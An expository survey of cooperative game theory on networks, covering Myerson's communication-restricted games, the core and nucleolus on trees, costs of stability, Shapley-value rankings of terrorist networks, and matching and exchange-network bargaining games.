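The high-degree nodes in the citation network presumably share many neighbours, so choosing all of them is redundant. The nucleolus of the dual game would not help with the choice, because it gives every node in all three networks the same score.

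Dharmawan also states that the m nodes with the highest Shapley values always reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best m nodes could reach. This is false in general. Suppose three hubs are all linked to the same 40 leaves, and two separate stars have 18 leaves each. Each hub has a Shapley value of about 10.02 and the centre of each star has about 9.05, so the three hubs rank highest. Together they reach only 43 nodes, about 54% of the 79 that one hub and the two centres reach.

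The 63% guarantee is for the greedy method, which repeatedly adds the node that reaches the most new nodes. It would choose one hub and then the two centres. *Past-Aware Game-Theoretic Centrality* (Zigliotto, 2025) combines the greedy method with the game-theoretic one. Its procedure chooses a group of r nodes one at a time, scoring each candidate by its average marginal contribution to a group that contains the nodes already chosen and is otherwise random. For value functions like reach, Zigliotto proves that the chosen group's value is at least r/(2r − 1) of the best possible, a guarantee that falls towards one half as r grows. The greedy method has the better guarantee for reach, but Zigliotto's procedure did consistently better in experiments where a node needed several active neighbours to become active.

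Researchers have mostly used values based on connection inside the group to look for key members of terrorist networks. These values are harder to compute. The general algorithm that Tarkowski and colleagues describe goes through every connected group, and a star with 30 leaves has more than a billion of them. For the pairs game on a tree, the path rule avoids going through these groups. The same star has only 465 pairs of nodes, and each pair's contribution takes one division. On networks with loops, two nodes may have many paths between them, so the path rule no longer applies, but sampling random orders still works.

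## Groups that can act only when connected

The connected-pairs game gives a group no credit for members who cannot reach each other inside it. Roger Myerson had already made this idea into a general construction in 1977, in *Graphs and Cooperation in Games*. It starts from any value function v and a network that shows which players can communicate. If the network splits a group into several parts, the group earns only what the parts earn separately:

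v′(S) = Σ v(T), where the sum runs over the connected parts T of S.

We call v′ the restricted game. A connected group keeps its original value.

Three players a, b and c earn nothing alone, 6 in any pair and 8 all together. If everyone can talk to everyone, the core is empty. Each pair must get at least 6, and the three pairs count each player twice, so the players would need at least 9 in total. If the players are instead connected in the line a–b–c, the pair {a, c} cannot cooperate without b, so its value falls to 0. Players a and b together must still get at least 6, which leaves at most 2 for c, and likewise a can get at most 2. The core consists of all allocations that give a and c between 0 and 2 each and the rest to b.

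The nucleolus is (1, 6, 1). The excesses of c and {a, b} add up to 8 − 6 = 2, so the smaller of the two is at most 1, and the same holds for a and {b, c}. Without the restriction, each player would get 8/3, so cutting the link between a and c more than doubles b's payoff.

### The Myerson value

The Myerson value is the Shapley value of the restricted game. On the line, the pairs {a, b} and {b, c} each have a Harsanyi dividend of 6, and the trio's is 8 − 12 = −4. Player b therefore gets 3 + 3 − 4/3 = 14/3, and a and c get 3 − 4/3 = 5/3 each.

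Myerson proved that only this rule satisfies two conditions. Yamada, Matsubae and Akamatsu (2025) call them component efficiency and fairness in *An Edge-Based Shapley Value for Supply Chain Network Analysis*. Component efficiency means that the members of each connected part of the network share exactly what that part is worth. Fairness means that adding a link changes the payoffs of the two players it connects by the same amount.

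To prove uniqueness, suppose two rules satisfy both conditions but disagree on some network, and choose such a network with as few links as possible. If we remove any link, the rules agree. By fairness, the gap between a player's payoffs under the two rules must then be the same for the two players that link joins. This holds for every link, so the gap is the same for everyone in a connected part. Both rules give the part the same total, so the gap is zero.

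In the example, without the link between b and c the Myerson value is (3, 3, 0). Adding the link raises the payoffs of b and c by 5/3 each and lowers a's by 4/3. The nucleolus also starts at (3, 3, 0), but the new link raises b's payoff by 3 and c's by only 1, so the nucleolus is not fair in this sense. Myerson also showed that, under the Myerson value, two players in a superadditive game never lose by forming a link between them, but third parties can, as a does here.

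The restricted game depends on whether a group is connected but not on how its members are linked. Four players in a row earn as much as the same four with all six possible links. Yamada and colleagues let the value depend on the set of links inside the group, which includes Myerson's construction as a special case. Component efficiency can then fail. For example, suppose k links are worth k² in total, and the network consists of a pair joined by one link and a separate row of three players. The pair gets 3, although its link alone is worth 1.

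They tested this measure on seven artificial supply networks. Removing the three nodes it ranked highest destroyed 93.4% of the supply value on average, compared with 88.1% when nodes were ranked by degree and 84.5% when they were ranked by betweenness. The comparison favours their measure because the measure ranks nodes by the same supply values that the test counts as lost.

### Why a tree always has a core

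On the line, the restriction turned an empty core into a non-empty one. More generally, if the game is superadditive, the core of the restricted game is non-empty on every tree. Le Breton, Owen and Weber (1992), in *Strongly Balanced Cooperative Games*, proved this by showing that every balanced collection of connected coalitions on a tree contains a partition of the players. Superadditivity ensures that no partition earns more than v(N), so the core is non-empty by the Bondareva–Shapley theorem.

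Gabrielle Demange, who found the result independently, gave a procedure that produces a core allocation directly. Choose any node as the root. Each node i then has a branch Bᵢ, which contains i and everything beyond it as seen from the root. Pay each node what it adds to the branches that start just beyond it:

xᵢ = v(Bᵢ) − Σ v(Bⱼ), where the sum runs over the neighbours j of i on the far side from the root.

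Within each branch, these payments add up to exactly the branch's value, because all the other terms cancel. The whole tree therefore gets v(N).

Now take any connected coalition S, and let i be its node closest to the root. S is the branch Bᵢ minus some smaller branches that hang off S, so its payoff is v(Bᵢ) minus the values of those smaller branches. By superadditivity, v(Bᵢ) is at least v(S) plus the same values, so S gets at least v(S). The value of a disconnected coalition is the sum of the values of its connected parts, and each part gets at least its own value. Every coalition therefore gets at least its value, which completes the proof.

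On the line a–b–c, the root a gives (2, 6, 0), the root c gives (0, 6, 2) and the root b gives (0, 8, 0). These are three of the four corners of the core. The end players' payoffs depend heavily on the choice of root, so any one of these allocations is a poor ranking. Averaging over all the roots removes the arbitrary choice and gives (2/3, 20/3, 2/3). *Average tree solution and subcore for acyclic graph games* (2008) notes that this average also always lies in the core of a superadditive game on a network without cycles.

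In *On group stability in hierarchies and networks*, Demange (2004) uses the result to explain why hierarchies are so common. When every subgroup can block an agreement, there may be no agreement that all of them accept. A hierarchy avoids this instability by giving autonomy and blocking power to only some subgroups.

### The nucleolus on a tree

Potters and Reijnierse (1995), in *Γ-component Additive Games*, prove that the nucleolus of a superadditive game on a tree is the only allocation that balances excesses across every link. For a link between i and j, this means that the smallest excess among connected coalitions that contain i but not j equals the smallest excess among those that contain j but not i.

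At (1, 6, 1), for example, the only connected coalition with a but not b is {a}, with an excess of 1. The connected coalitions with b but not a are {b}, with an excess of 6, and {b, c}, with an excess of 7 − 6 = 1. The smallest excess is therefore 1 on both sides of the link between a and b, and the same is true of the link between b and c.

This is the prekernel condition from the computation of convex games, except that it applies only to linked pairs and the game need not be convex. A tree with n nodes therefore has n − 1 conditions instead of one for every pair. The game on the line, for example, is not convex, because v(ab) + v(bc) = 12 exceeds v(abc) + v(b) = 8.

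The proof uses Kohlberg's test. Potters and Reijnierse first show that an allocation that balances every link must be in the core. Take a connected coalition S with excess at most t, and a link from a member i to an outsider j. Since the link is balanced, some connected coalition contains j but not i and also has excess at most t. On a tree this coalition cannot overlap S, because the only way from j into S is through i. Repeating this step outwards covers the whole tree with separate coalitions, all with excess at most t. This partition is balanced, with weight 1 on each coalition. For a disconnected coalition, each part has an excess no larger than the whole, so one can combine the partitions that contain the parts.

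On a star we can solve the conditions by hand if a connected group's value depends only on its size. Let a connected group of k players be worth f(k), where f(1) = 0 and f never falls as k grows. The only connected group that contains a given leaf but not the centre is the leaf alone, whose excess is its payoff y. A group of k players that includes the centre misses n − k leaves, so its excess is f(n) − (n − k)y − f(k). The smallest of these must equal y, which gives

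y = the minimum of (f(n) − f(k)) / (n − k + 1) over k = 1, …, n − 1.

At k = 1 the expression is f(n)/n, the equal share, so a leaf never gets more than the centre. It gets less if and only if f(k) > (k − 1)f(n)/n for some k. The nucleolus therefore ranks the centre of a star above the leaves exactly when the game fails the equal-split test used for the reach and pairs games.

The Myerson value can lie outside the core even when the network is a tree. One example is a star with three leaves where every connected group of two or more players is worth 1 and a single player is worth 0. The only core allocation gives 1 to the centre and 0 to each leaf. The Myerson value gives 3/4 to the centre and 1/12 to each leaf, so the centre and two leaves together get 11/12, although they could earn 1 on their own.

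### What cycles change

Le Breton and colleagues also prove the converse, that on any network with a cycle, some superadditive game has an empty core. If the cycle has k nodes, let a group be worth 1 when it contains at least k − 1 of them and 0 otherwise. Two separate groups can never both do so, so the game is superadditive. But the k groups that each leave out one node of the cycle are all connected, and with weights of 1/(k − 1) their weighted worths add up to k/(k − 1), more than the 1 available.

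An outsider can still make such a game stable by paying a subsidy. In the three-player example without the restriction, where the network is a triangle, paying each player 3 satisfies every pair. These payoffs total 9, but the players earn 8, so the subsidy is 1. The relative cost of stability is the smallest total payoff that satisfies every group, divided by the most the players can earn in any partition into groups. In this example, it is 9/8.

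*Bounding the Cost of Stability in Games over Interaction Networks* (Meir, Zick and colleagues, 2013) bounds this ratio by the network's treewidth for games with non-negative values. Treewidth is defined by covering the network with sets of nodes, called bags, and arranging the bags in a tree. Both ends of every link must share a bag, and the bags that contain any given node must form a connected piece of the tree. The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus 1, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any such arrangement. A tree has treewidth 1 and a ring has treewidth 2.

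The relative cost of stability is at most the treewidth plus 1, and for every treewidth of at least 2, some game reaches this bound. Games on trees need no subsidy, although the bound for them is 2. If the bags form a single row, the relative cost of stability is at most the width. A ring has such a row of width 2, so a game on a ring never needs total payments of more than twice what the players can earn.

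For simple games, the proof uses a payment procedure that works through the tree of bags from its leaves to a root. Whenever the nodes still present in a bag and below it include a connected winning group, the procedure pays 1 to each remaining node in the bag and removes all the nodes in and below it. Any connected winning group that loses a member in this step includes a paid node, because otherwise it would lie wholly below the bag and the procedure would have found it earlier. Each round pays out at most the treewidth plus 1 and removes a winning group that shares no members with those found in earlier rounds. Meir and colleagues extend the result to other games by splitting off one simple game at a time.

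They also refute an earlier conjecture that the bound could be the largest number of neighbours any node has. Even when no node has more than six neighbours, games on large enough networks can require any multiple of the available value. These are worst cases over all value functions, so a particular game on a complicated network may need no subsidy.

Cycles can also destroy convexity. The game v(S) = |S| − 1 is convex when everyone can communicate. On a ring of four nodes, the groups {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 1} are worth 2 each, and the whole ring is worth 3. Their overlap {1, 3} is disconnected, so it is worth 0. Since 2 + 2 exceeds 3 + 0, the restricted game is not convex.

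Igarashi (2017) shows in *Supermodular Games on Social Networks* that the restriction is guaranteed to preserve convexity if and only if the network is cycle-complete, meaning that all the nodes of any cycle are linked to each other. Examples include trees and fully linked communities that touch at single nodes. For the restricted game to be convex on such a network, v only has to satisfy the convexity inequality for connected groups whose union and overlap are also connected. The nucleolus can then be computed in polynomial time.

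The nucleolus can still be uninformative. In Igarashi's example, a treasure hunt by 11 players, a connected group of k players is worth k². This is the squared-size game from the discussion of connected pairs, and its nucleolus gives all 11 players the same payoff.

### Why a simple network can still be hard

Restricting the game to connected groups makes computation easier on some networks, because it leaves fewer groups to consider. A line of 100 nodes has 5,050 connected groups and a ring of 100 nodes has 9,901. Igarashi cites a result by Elkind that many solutions can be computed in time polynomial in the number of connected groups.

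A star with 100 nodes has more than 6 × 10²⁹ connected groups, because the centre can join with any selection of the 99 leaves. If the values follow no pattern, every one of these groups must be checked. Stability and ease of computation therefore don't always go together. A game on a ring has few groups to check but may have an empty core, while a superadditive game on a star always has a non-empty core but may have too many groups to check.

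Igarashi's results depend heavily on the value function. In the table, "no better partition" means the players cannot earn more than v(N) by splitting into connected groups.

| Problem | Cycle-complete network, convexity condition | Star, no better partition | Tree, any non-negative values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the core non-empty? | Always | Always | co-NP-complete |
| Find a core allocation | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-hard |
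| Check a core allocation | Polynomial | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Find the nucleolus | Polynomial | NP-hard | Δ₂ᵖ-hard |

On a star where no partition of the players earns more than the whole group, one core allocation gives each leaf what it earns alone and the centre the rest. Demange's procedure, with the centre as the root, produces this allocation without using the values of most groups. The nucleolus, however, depends on the worst-treated group, which could be any of them. The Myerson value is also NP-hard to compute on such a star.

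The hardness proof starts from satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by some assignment of true and false to its variables. Each leaf stands for a variable. A group of the centre and some leaves stands for the assignment in which exactly those leaves' variables are true, and the group's value depends on whether that assignment satisfies the formula. Finding the worst-treated group then means finding a satisfying assignment.

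Igarashi's game includes an extra leaf that can destroy a group's value by joining it, so the game is not superadditive. But requiring superadditivity would not help. On a star with n nodes, let a group made up of the centre and t leaves be worth t, plus ½ if the corresponding assignment satisfies the formula. The exceptions are the whole star, which is worth n, and single nodes, which are worth 0. (The all-true and all-false assignments can be checked separately.) Every leaf that joins the centre's group adds at least ½, so this game is superadditive.

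If no assignment satisfies the formula, this game passes the test for the equal split, and the nucleolus gives 1 to every node. If some assignment satisfies it, the corresponding group has an excess of only ½ at the equal split, while any leaf outside the group has an excess of 1 on its own. The link between that leaf and the centre is then out of balance, so the equal split is not the nucleolus. Even checking whether the nucleolus gives every node the same amount is therefore co-NP-hard on a star.

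### Ranking the members of covert networks

Connectivity games have had their most publicised use in counterterrorism, where an agency with limited staff has to decide whom to watch. In *Cooperative game theoretic centrality analysis of terrorist networks*, Lindelauf, Hamers and Husslage (2013) ranked the people behind the Bali bombing of 2002 and the attacks of September 11, 2001. They combined the communication network with facts about individuals, such as their money or bomb-making skills. According to *Math helps to find terrorists*, an article in the Tilburg University newspaper Univers, the personal data included attendance at meetings and training camps, and signs of radicalisation such as suicide testaments.

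Their value function is stricter than Myerson's. A connected group's value depends on its members and links, but a disconnected group gets 0, even if one of its parts could act alone. For the Bali network, *Computational Analysis of Connectivity Games* (Michalak, Rahwan and colleagues, 2013) gives a connected group's value as the number of links inside the group divided by their total weight. This is the reciprocal of the average weight, so heavy communication lowers a group's value, presumably because it makes a cell easier to detect.

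The Shapley value of this game put Azahari bin Husin, the bomb expert whom investigators considered the brain of the operation, among the top five. It ranked Feri, a suicide bomber, third. Degree, closeness and betweenness ranked both men low. The result is encouraging, but the analysts chose the value function after the attack, when their roles were already known.

In a follow-up, *Ranking Terrorists in Networks* (2014), Husslage, Borm and colleagues changed the value of a disconnected group from 0 to that of its most effective connected part, since part of a cell can still carry out an attack. A connected group of two or more is worth the sum of its members' weights multiplied by the strength of its strongest link. They applied this to the 19 hijackers of September 11, with 33 links between them. Using the 9/11 Commission's report, they gave Mohamed Atta and Ziad Jarrah a weight of 4, Marwan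 Al-Shehhi and Khalid Al-Mihdhar 3, Nawaf Alhazmi 2 and everyone else 1. All links had a strength of 1.

The top five were Atta, Jarrah, Al-Shehhi, Alhazmi and Hani Hanjour. The first three places mostly reflect the weights, but Hanjour's must come from the network, because he had a weight of 1 and still ranked above Al-Mihdhar.

Husslage and colleagues tested the ranking by adding or deleting up to four links at random, by changing the weights of four random members, and by strengthening one link at a time. The top five usually changed little. In one example with four links missing, Al-Mihdhar replaced Hanjour and the other four stayed. These tests show that small errors in the data have little effect on the ranking, but they cannot show that it would have identified the right people before the attack, when an analyst would have had to guess the weights.

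Lindelauf and colleagues see the use of both network and personal data as the advantage of their approach. That advantage comes from the value function, so any division rule would share it. *A New Approximation Method for the Shapley Value* (2016), from the same group, gives a reason for choosing the Shapley value in particular: it is easy to justify to users because the conditions that characterise it have appealing real-world interpretations.

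Another reason is that the nucleolus does badly in these games. In the simplest version of the 2013 game, every connected group, including a single member, is worth 1. The values of the n members add up to n, but the whole network is worth only 1, so the nucleolus does not exist. The prenucleolus gives everyone 1/n on every connected network. The excesses of the single members add up to 1 − n, so only the equal split makes the smallest of them as large as possible. Under that split, every larger group has a larger excess than a single member.

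With the 2014 value function and links of equal strength, the nucleolus exists but depends very little on the network. Giving each member their own weight is a core allocation. If the network stays connected without member i, the others can earn the total minus i's weight, so no core allocation gives i more than that weight. Only members whose removal would split the network can get more. If there are no such members, the nucleolus equals the weights that the analysts assigned.

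The Shapley value is hard to compute here too. Michalak and colleagues prove that computing it is #P-hard even when every connected group is worth 1. Their exact algorithm goes through only the connected groups, and took 38 minutes on a September 11 network with 36 members and 125 links, where a general method would have taken weeks. Van Campen, Hamers and colleagues (2018) only approximated the value for a wider network of 69 members, in *A new approximation method for the Shapley value*. Hamers, Lindelauf and Husslage later ranked the members of the network behind the Paris attack of November 2015 and the Brussels attack of March 2016, in *Analysing ISIS Zerkani Network using the Shapley Value*.

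## Pairs that trade: matching games and power in exchange networks

In Myerson's construction, a connected group of any size can act together. Many markets allow only pairs, and each player can join just one pair at a time, as when a house has one buyer or a tennis player has one doubles partner. The matching game describes such markets. The link between i and j has a weight w(ij), which is what the two can earn together. A matching is a set of links that have no node in common, and a coalition is worth the weight of the heaviest matching among its members:

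v(S) = max Σ w(ij), where the sum runs over the links of a matching inside S.

A player with ten links uses all of them in the link-weight game but can use only one in the matching game, where the other nine matter as alternatives in a negotiation. The matching game's payoffs therefore measure bargaining power, and sociologists have compared such predicted payoffs with what people earn when they bargain on networks in a laboratory.

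### Two-sided markets

If every link joins a seller to a buyer, the matching game is called an assignment game. Shapley and Shubik introduced it in 1971 and proved that its core is never empty. Raghavan and Sudhölter, in *On Assignment Games*, state the theorem in terms of a linear program. Let y(ij) be the fraction of the time that i and j work together. The program is to

maximise Σ w(ij) y(ij), where each player's fractions add up to at most 1 and none is negative.

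Its dual puts a price xᵢ on each player's time:

minimise Σ xᵢ subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≥ w(ij) for every link, and xᵢ ≥ 0 for every player.

The core is exactly the set of optimal solutions of the dual.

The proof first shows that part-time partnerships are never worth more in total than full-time ones in a two-sided market. Suppose some part-time links in an optimal timetable form a loop. The loop has an even number of links, so one can move time from every second link to the links in between without overloading anyone. In at least one direction, this shift does not lower the total, and it can continue until some link is no longer part-time. If the part-time links form no loop, the same shift works along a path. Repeating these shifts removes every part-time link, so the best timetable is worth v(N). By linear programming duality, the smallest total in the dual is also v(N).

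An optimal dual solution thus adds up to v(N) and gives every linked pair at least its weight. A coalition's value is the sum of the weights of its matched pairs, so every coalition gets at least its value. Conversely, a core allocation satisfies the dual's inequalities and adds up to v(N), so it is an optimal dual solution.

In any matching game with a non-empty core, two-sided or not, core payoffs give each pair in a heaviest matching exactly its weight and each unmatched player nothing. This is because each matched pair must get at least its weight, and these weights already add up to v(N). If there are several heaviest matchings, the result holds for all of them.

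The division can be very uneven. In the glove game, each player owns either a left glove or a right glove, and a pair with one of each is worth 1. With 100 owners on each side, the nucleolus gives everyone ½. If one more owner of a right glove arrives, each right glove is left out of some heaviest matching, so all 101 owners of right gloves get 0 and each owner of a left glove gets 1.

The star with unit links is a glove game with a single left glove. It is also the game used to show that the Myerson value can lie outside the core. The centre gets 1 in the core but only 3/4 under the Shapley value.

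### Triangles and paths

On a triangle with unit links, the matching game is majority voting among three people. Its core is empty because the three pairs, each working half-time, would earn 3/2 in total, but the whole group earns only 1. *The Complexity of Matching Games* (Benedek, Biró and colleagues, 2022) gives this comparison as a general test. The core is non-empty exactly when the heaviest matching weighs as much as the heaviest half-matching, in which each link may run full-time, half-time or not at all.

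A network that contains a triangle can still have a nonempty core. One example is a triangle b, c, d with a fourth player, a, attached to b. The players can form the pairs ab and cd, which are together worth 2, and no timetable for the four players can earn more. Whitmeyer (1997), in *Applying General Equilibrium Analysis & Game Theory to Exchange Networks*, calls this network the stem. In its core, each pair splits 1, and b gets at least as much as either c or d.

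On a path of four nodes with unit links, the heaviest matching joins nodes 1 and 2 and nodes 3 and 4. In the core each of these pairs gets 1, so the payoffs are (x₁, 1 − x₁, 1 − x₄, x₄). The excess of the middle pair {2, 3} is 1 − x₁ − x₄. Together with x₁ and x₄, it sums to 1. The nucleolus makes the smallest of these three numbers as large as possible, so each is 1/3 and the payoffs are (1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1/3). The middle nodes earn more because they could trade with each other, while an end node has only one possible partner.

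A path of five nodes, by contrast, has three heaviest matchings, each with two links and each leaving out a different one of nodes 1, 3 and 5. These three nodes get 0 in the core and nodes 2 and 4 get 1 each, so the core contains only (0, 1, 0, 1, 0). The middle node has the highest betweenness and closeness, yet it gets nothing because its two neighbours can always trade with the end nodes instead and need not offer it anything.

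| Network with unit links | Nucleolus | Shapley value | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path of four | 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | 5/12, 7/12, 7/12, 5/12 | 0, 2, 2, 0 |
| Path of five | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 13/60, 19/30, 3/10, 19/30, 13/60 | 0, 3, 4, 3, 0 |
| Star: centre, then each leaf | 1, 0 | 3/4, 1/12 | 3, 0 |
| Stem: a, b, c, d | 1/4, 3/4, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 2/3, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 2, 0, 0 |

The Shapley value also ranks the middle of the five-node path below its neighbours, so this reversal comes from the value function, and the division rule determines its size. The Shapley value gives the middle node more than the ends, while the nucleolus treats all three as equally dispensable.

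### How the algorithms work

When the core is non-empty, only pairs and single players matter for computing the nucleolus. Any coalition splits into matched pairs and unmatched players, and its excess is the sum of theirs. In the core none of these excesses is negative, so the coalition's excess is at least as large as that of any of its parts. If the coalition is still free in some round of linear programs, at least one of its parts is free too. Each round therefore needs only one inequality per player and one per link. This does not hold for the fractional matching games described earlier, where a free trio could have a smaller excess than every free pair and single player.

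In 1994 Solymosi and Raghavan used this fact to compute the nucleolus of an assignment game in on the order of n⁴ steps without linear programming. Their method also relies on the shape of the core, which has one corner that is best for all the sellers at once and another that is best for all the buyers. The algorithm starts at the sellers' corner and moves towards the buyers'. Raghavan and Sudhölter work through an example with these weights:

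| | Buyer 1 | Buyer 2 | Buyer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Seller 2 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Seller 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The heaviest matching pairs each seller with the buyer of the same number, for a total of 19. At the sellers' corner, the sellers get (6, 4, 6) and the buyers get (0, 1, 2). Apart from the matched pairs, whose excess is always 0, three coalitions have an excess of 0: buyer 1 alone, seller 1 with buyer 2, and seller 2 with buyer 3.

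To raise all three excesses at the same speed, buyer 1 must gain 1 unit, so seller 1 loses 1. Buyer 2 must then gain 2 so that buyer 2 and seller 1 together gain 1, which means seller 2 loses 2. By the same reasoning, buyer 3 gains 3 and seller 3 loses 3. These changes lower the excess of seller 3 with buyer 2 from 2 to 1, where it meets the three rising excesses. The payoffs are now (5, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 5).

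The excesses of seller 3 with buyer 2 and seller 2 with buyer 3 always add up to 2, so both are now fixed at 1. Sellers 2 and 3 must therefore lose equal amounts. Buyers 2 and 3 each gain 2 for every 1 that buyer 1 gains, until seller 2's falling payoff meets the smallest rising excess at 4/3. Buyer 1 has then gained 1/3, and the payoffs are (14/3, 4/3, 7/3) for the sellers and (4/3, 11/3, 17/3) for the buyers. Buyer 1, seller 2, and the pair of seller 1 and buyer 2 now have excesses of 4/3 each. These always add up to 4, so no further improvement is possible and this is the nucleolus. In larger markets, the algorithm finds each direction by computing longest paths in a directed graph of such dependencies.

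Biró, Kern and Paulusma extended the method in 2012 to every matching game with a non-empty core. They replace each player with two copies, one on each side of a market, and each link with two links of half the weight.

An empty core is harder to handle because the shortfalls of separate pairs add up. Suppose a network consists of two separate triangles whose links are each worth 1. Giving everyone 1/3 leaves every linked pair 1/3 short, and a coalition of one pair from each triangle is 2/3 short. The coalition with the largest shortfall can therefore consist of many pairs, and checking pairs one at a time will not find it.

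Kern and Paulusma solved the case where every link has weight one in 2003. Their algorithm uses the Gallai–Edmonds decomposition, which sorts the nodes of a network by whether some largest matching leaves them out. The five-node path, with its two kinds of nodes, is a simple example. The method also works when each link's weight is the sum of positive numbers attached to its two players.

In 1998, Faigle, Kern and colleagues asked whether the nucleolus of a matching game with arbitrary weights can be computed in polynomial time. Könemann, Pashkovich and Toth gave an algorithm that does this twenty years later, in *Computing the Nucleolus of Weighted Cooperative Matching Games in Polynomial Time* (2018). A matching is tight at an allocation if the players it joins form a worst-treated coalition there. The paper focuses on the matchings that are tight at every least-core allocation, and on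 the allocations at which only those matchings are tight. The nucleolus is one of these allocations. Known inequalities for matchings describe these allocations compactly enough for the usual sequence of linear programs to run in polynomial time. The algorithm still needs the ellipsoid method, and nobody has found a purely combinatorial replacement.

The Shapley value of the matching game is #P-complete to compute even with unit links, although Bousquet found a polynomial-time algorithm for trees, and Greco and colleagues extended it to networks of bounded treewidth. The nucleolus is thus easier to compute exactly than the Shapley value, as it is in the vertex connectivity game with a veto player.

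### Players with several partners

In a b-matching game, each player i can have up to b(i) partners. Raising the centre's limit can lower its payoff, even on a star. Suppose the star has three leaves, each leaf can have one partner, and each link is worth 1. If the centre can have two partners, the total is 2 and one leaf is always left over, so the leaves compete and the centre gets the full 2. If it can have three, no leaf is left over. The game is then the link-weight game, and the nucleolus gives the centre 3/2 and each leaf 1/2.

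Gangam, Taherijam and Vazirani (2025) show in *On the Core of the b-Matching Game* that, on any star, an allocation with no negative payoffs is in the core exactly when no leaf gets more than its marginal contribution to the grand coalition. In the example, a leaf's marginal contribution is 0 when the centre has two places and 1 when it has three.

On other networks the core is hard to work with, because a coalition's links can share players, and its excess is then no longer the sum of the excesses of pairs. If each link can be used only once, deciding whether an allocation is in the core is co-NP-complete, even in two-sided markets where every link is worth 1 and each player has at most three partners. If each player has at most two partners, the problem takes polynomial time.

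For the version in which two players may repeat the same deal, which had been open, Gangam and colleagues proved that checking whether a given allocation is in the core is co-NP-complete, so it can be infeasible. Finding a core allocation is easy, because any optimal solution of the dual program gives one. Sotomayor had already shown in 1992 that the core of this two-sided game is never empty.

The proof starts from the knapsack problem, the problem of deciding whether some set of items with total size at most C has a total value above A. Each item, with size cᵢ and value aᵢ, becomes a leaf of a star, and that leaf has room for cᵢ deals worth aᵢ + 1 each. The centre has room for C deals and is paid A. Each leaf's pay is set so that a coalition that uses all of the leaf's deals gains exactly aᵢ from including it. An underpaid coalition then corresponds exactly to a set of items that solves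 the knapsack problem. These payments need not add up to v(N), so the proof adds two players to correct the total. The knapsack problem is hard only when its numbers are large, so the proof does not show that the question is hard when every player has room for just a few deals.

The nucleolus is no easier. *Computing the Nucleon of Matching Games* (Aziz and Csáji, 2026) cites a proof that even recognising the nucleolus is NP-hard in two-sided markets where every link is worth one unit, each player can have at most three partners, and nobody has more than seven links. The general case of at most two partners each is still open, though fast algorithms exist for some versions, such as two-sided markets where everyone's limit is exactly two.

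### Measuring shortfalls as fractions

The nucleolus treats a coalition that gets 90 instead of 100 as worse off than one that gets ½ instead of 1. Faigle and colleagues proposed the nucleon in 1998 as an alternative that compares the ratios x(S)/v(S) for all coalitions S other than N with a positive value. The nucleon consists of the allocations with no negative payoffs that make the smallest ratio as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on.

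On the triangle with unit links, the nucleon gives each player 1/3, so every pair gets two thirds of its value. No matching game requires a guarantee lower than two thirds. When the core is non-empty, the nucleon lies inside it, and on the four-node path with unit links it equals the nucleolus. With link weights of 5, 4 and 2 along the path, the nucleolus is (1, 4, 1, 1), while Aziz and Csáji compute the nucleon as (2/3, 13/3, 1, 1). The difference comes from the last ratios of payoff to value that the nucleon compares. Nodes 2 and 3 can earn 4 together, while nodes 1, 3 and 4 can earn only 2, so moving 1/3 from node 1 to node 2 makes both ratios 4/3.

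The nucleon is awkward as a centrality measure because it can contain many allocations and because a player's payoff can depend on players in an unconnected part of the network. For two linked players, it contains every split, because neither is worth anything alone. If a linked pair is added to the network without being connected to the triangle, the nucleon gives the pair only 4/5 of the 1 it earns and the rest goes to the triangle, raising the ratios there, whereas the nucleolus gives the pair the full 1.

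Aziz and Csáji use this transfer to prove that the nucleon is hard to compute when players can have up to three partners. They add a separate pair to any such game. The pair gets its full value exactly when the original game has a non-empty core, which is co-NP-hard to decide. Faigle and colleagues had already found a polynomial-time algorithm for ordinary matching games, and Aziz and Csáji replace its linear programs with matchings, shortest paths and minimum-cost flows. When players can have at most two partners, they reduce computing the nucleon to finding a shortest non-zero cycle, a problem whose complexity is unknown.

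The hardness result also applies to games in which one player owns several nodes, which researchers use to model international kidney exchange. Each node is a patient with a willing but incompatible donor, a link means that two patients can swap donors, and each country is a player. The nucleon is NP-hard to compute even if no country has more than three patients. Benedek and colleagues report simulations that used four rules, including the nucleolus and the Shapley value, to set each country's target number of transplants. The Shapley value gave the best results.

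### Balanced outcomes

A different line of work starts from how two people bargain. Suppose i and j are partners. The outside option aᵢ is the most that i could get by making some other neighbour k an offer just good enough to accept, which is the largest value of w(ik) − xₖ, or 0 if that is negative. An outcome is stable if nobody gets less than their outside option. The sociologists Karen Cook and Toshio Yamagishi proposed in 1992 that partners should also gain equally from their deal:

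xᵢ − aᵢ = xⱼ − aⱼ for every pair of partners i and j.

A stable outcome with this property is called balanced. On the four-node path, node 1 has no outside option, and node 2 could get 1 − x₃ from node 3, which is 1/3 if node 3's payoff x₃ is 2/3. Nodes 1 and 2 then split the remaining 2/3 equally, so node 1 gets 1/3 and node 2 gets 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, which are their payoffs in the nucleolus.

The agreement arises because, in a stable outcome, the worst-treated coalition that contains i but not j is either i alone or i with the best alternative partner, and its excess is xᵢ − aᵢ. Balance is therefore the prekernel condition sᵢⱼ = sⱼᵢ applied to partners. For two players who are not partners, both sides are 0, because each can form a coalition with an excess of 0, either with a partner or alone. *The cooperative game theory foundations of network bargaining games* (Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues,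 2010) uses this connection to show that the balanced outcomes are exactly the allocations in both the core and the prekernel.

When the core is non-empty, the nucleolus lies in both the core and the kernel, so it is a balanced outcome. This gives a short proof of Kleinberg and Tardos's 2008 theorem that a network has a balanced outcome if and only if it has a stable one. Their own proof is constructive, and they gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds all the balanced outcomes.

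A network may have many balanced outcomes. On a ring of four nodes with unit links, the core contains every allocation (t, 1 − t, t, 1 − t) with t between 0 and 1. Each player's outside option equals their payoff, so nobody gains from their deal over the alternative, and all of these allocations are balanced. The nucleolus is the allocation with t = ½. Bateni and colleagues recommend the nucleolus because it gives a single prediction, while the core and the balanced outcomes can leave a wide range.

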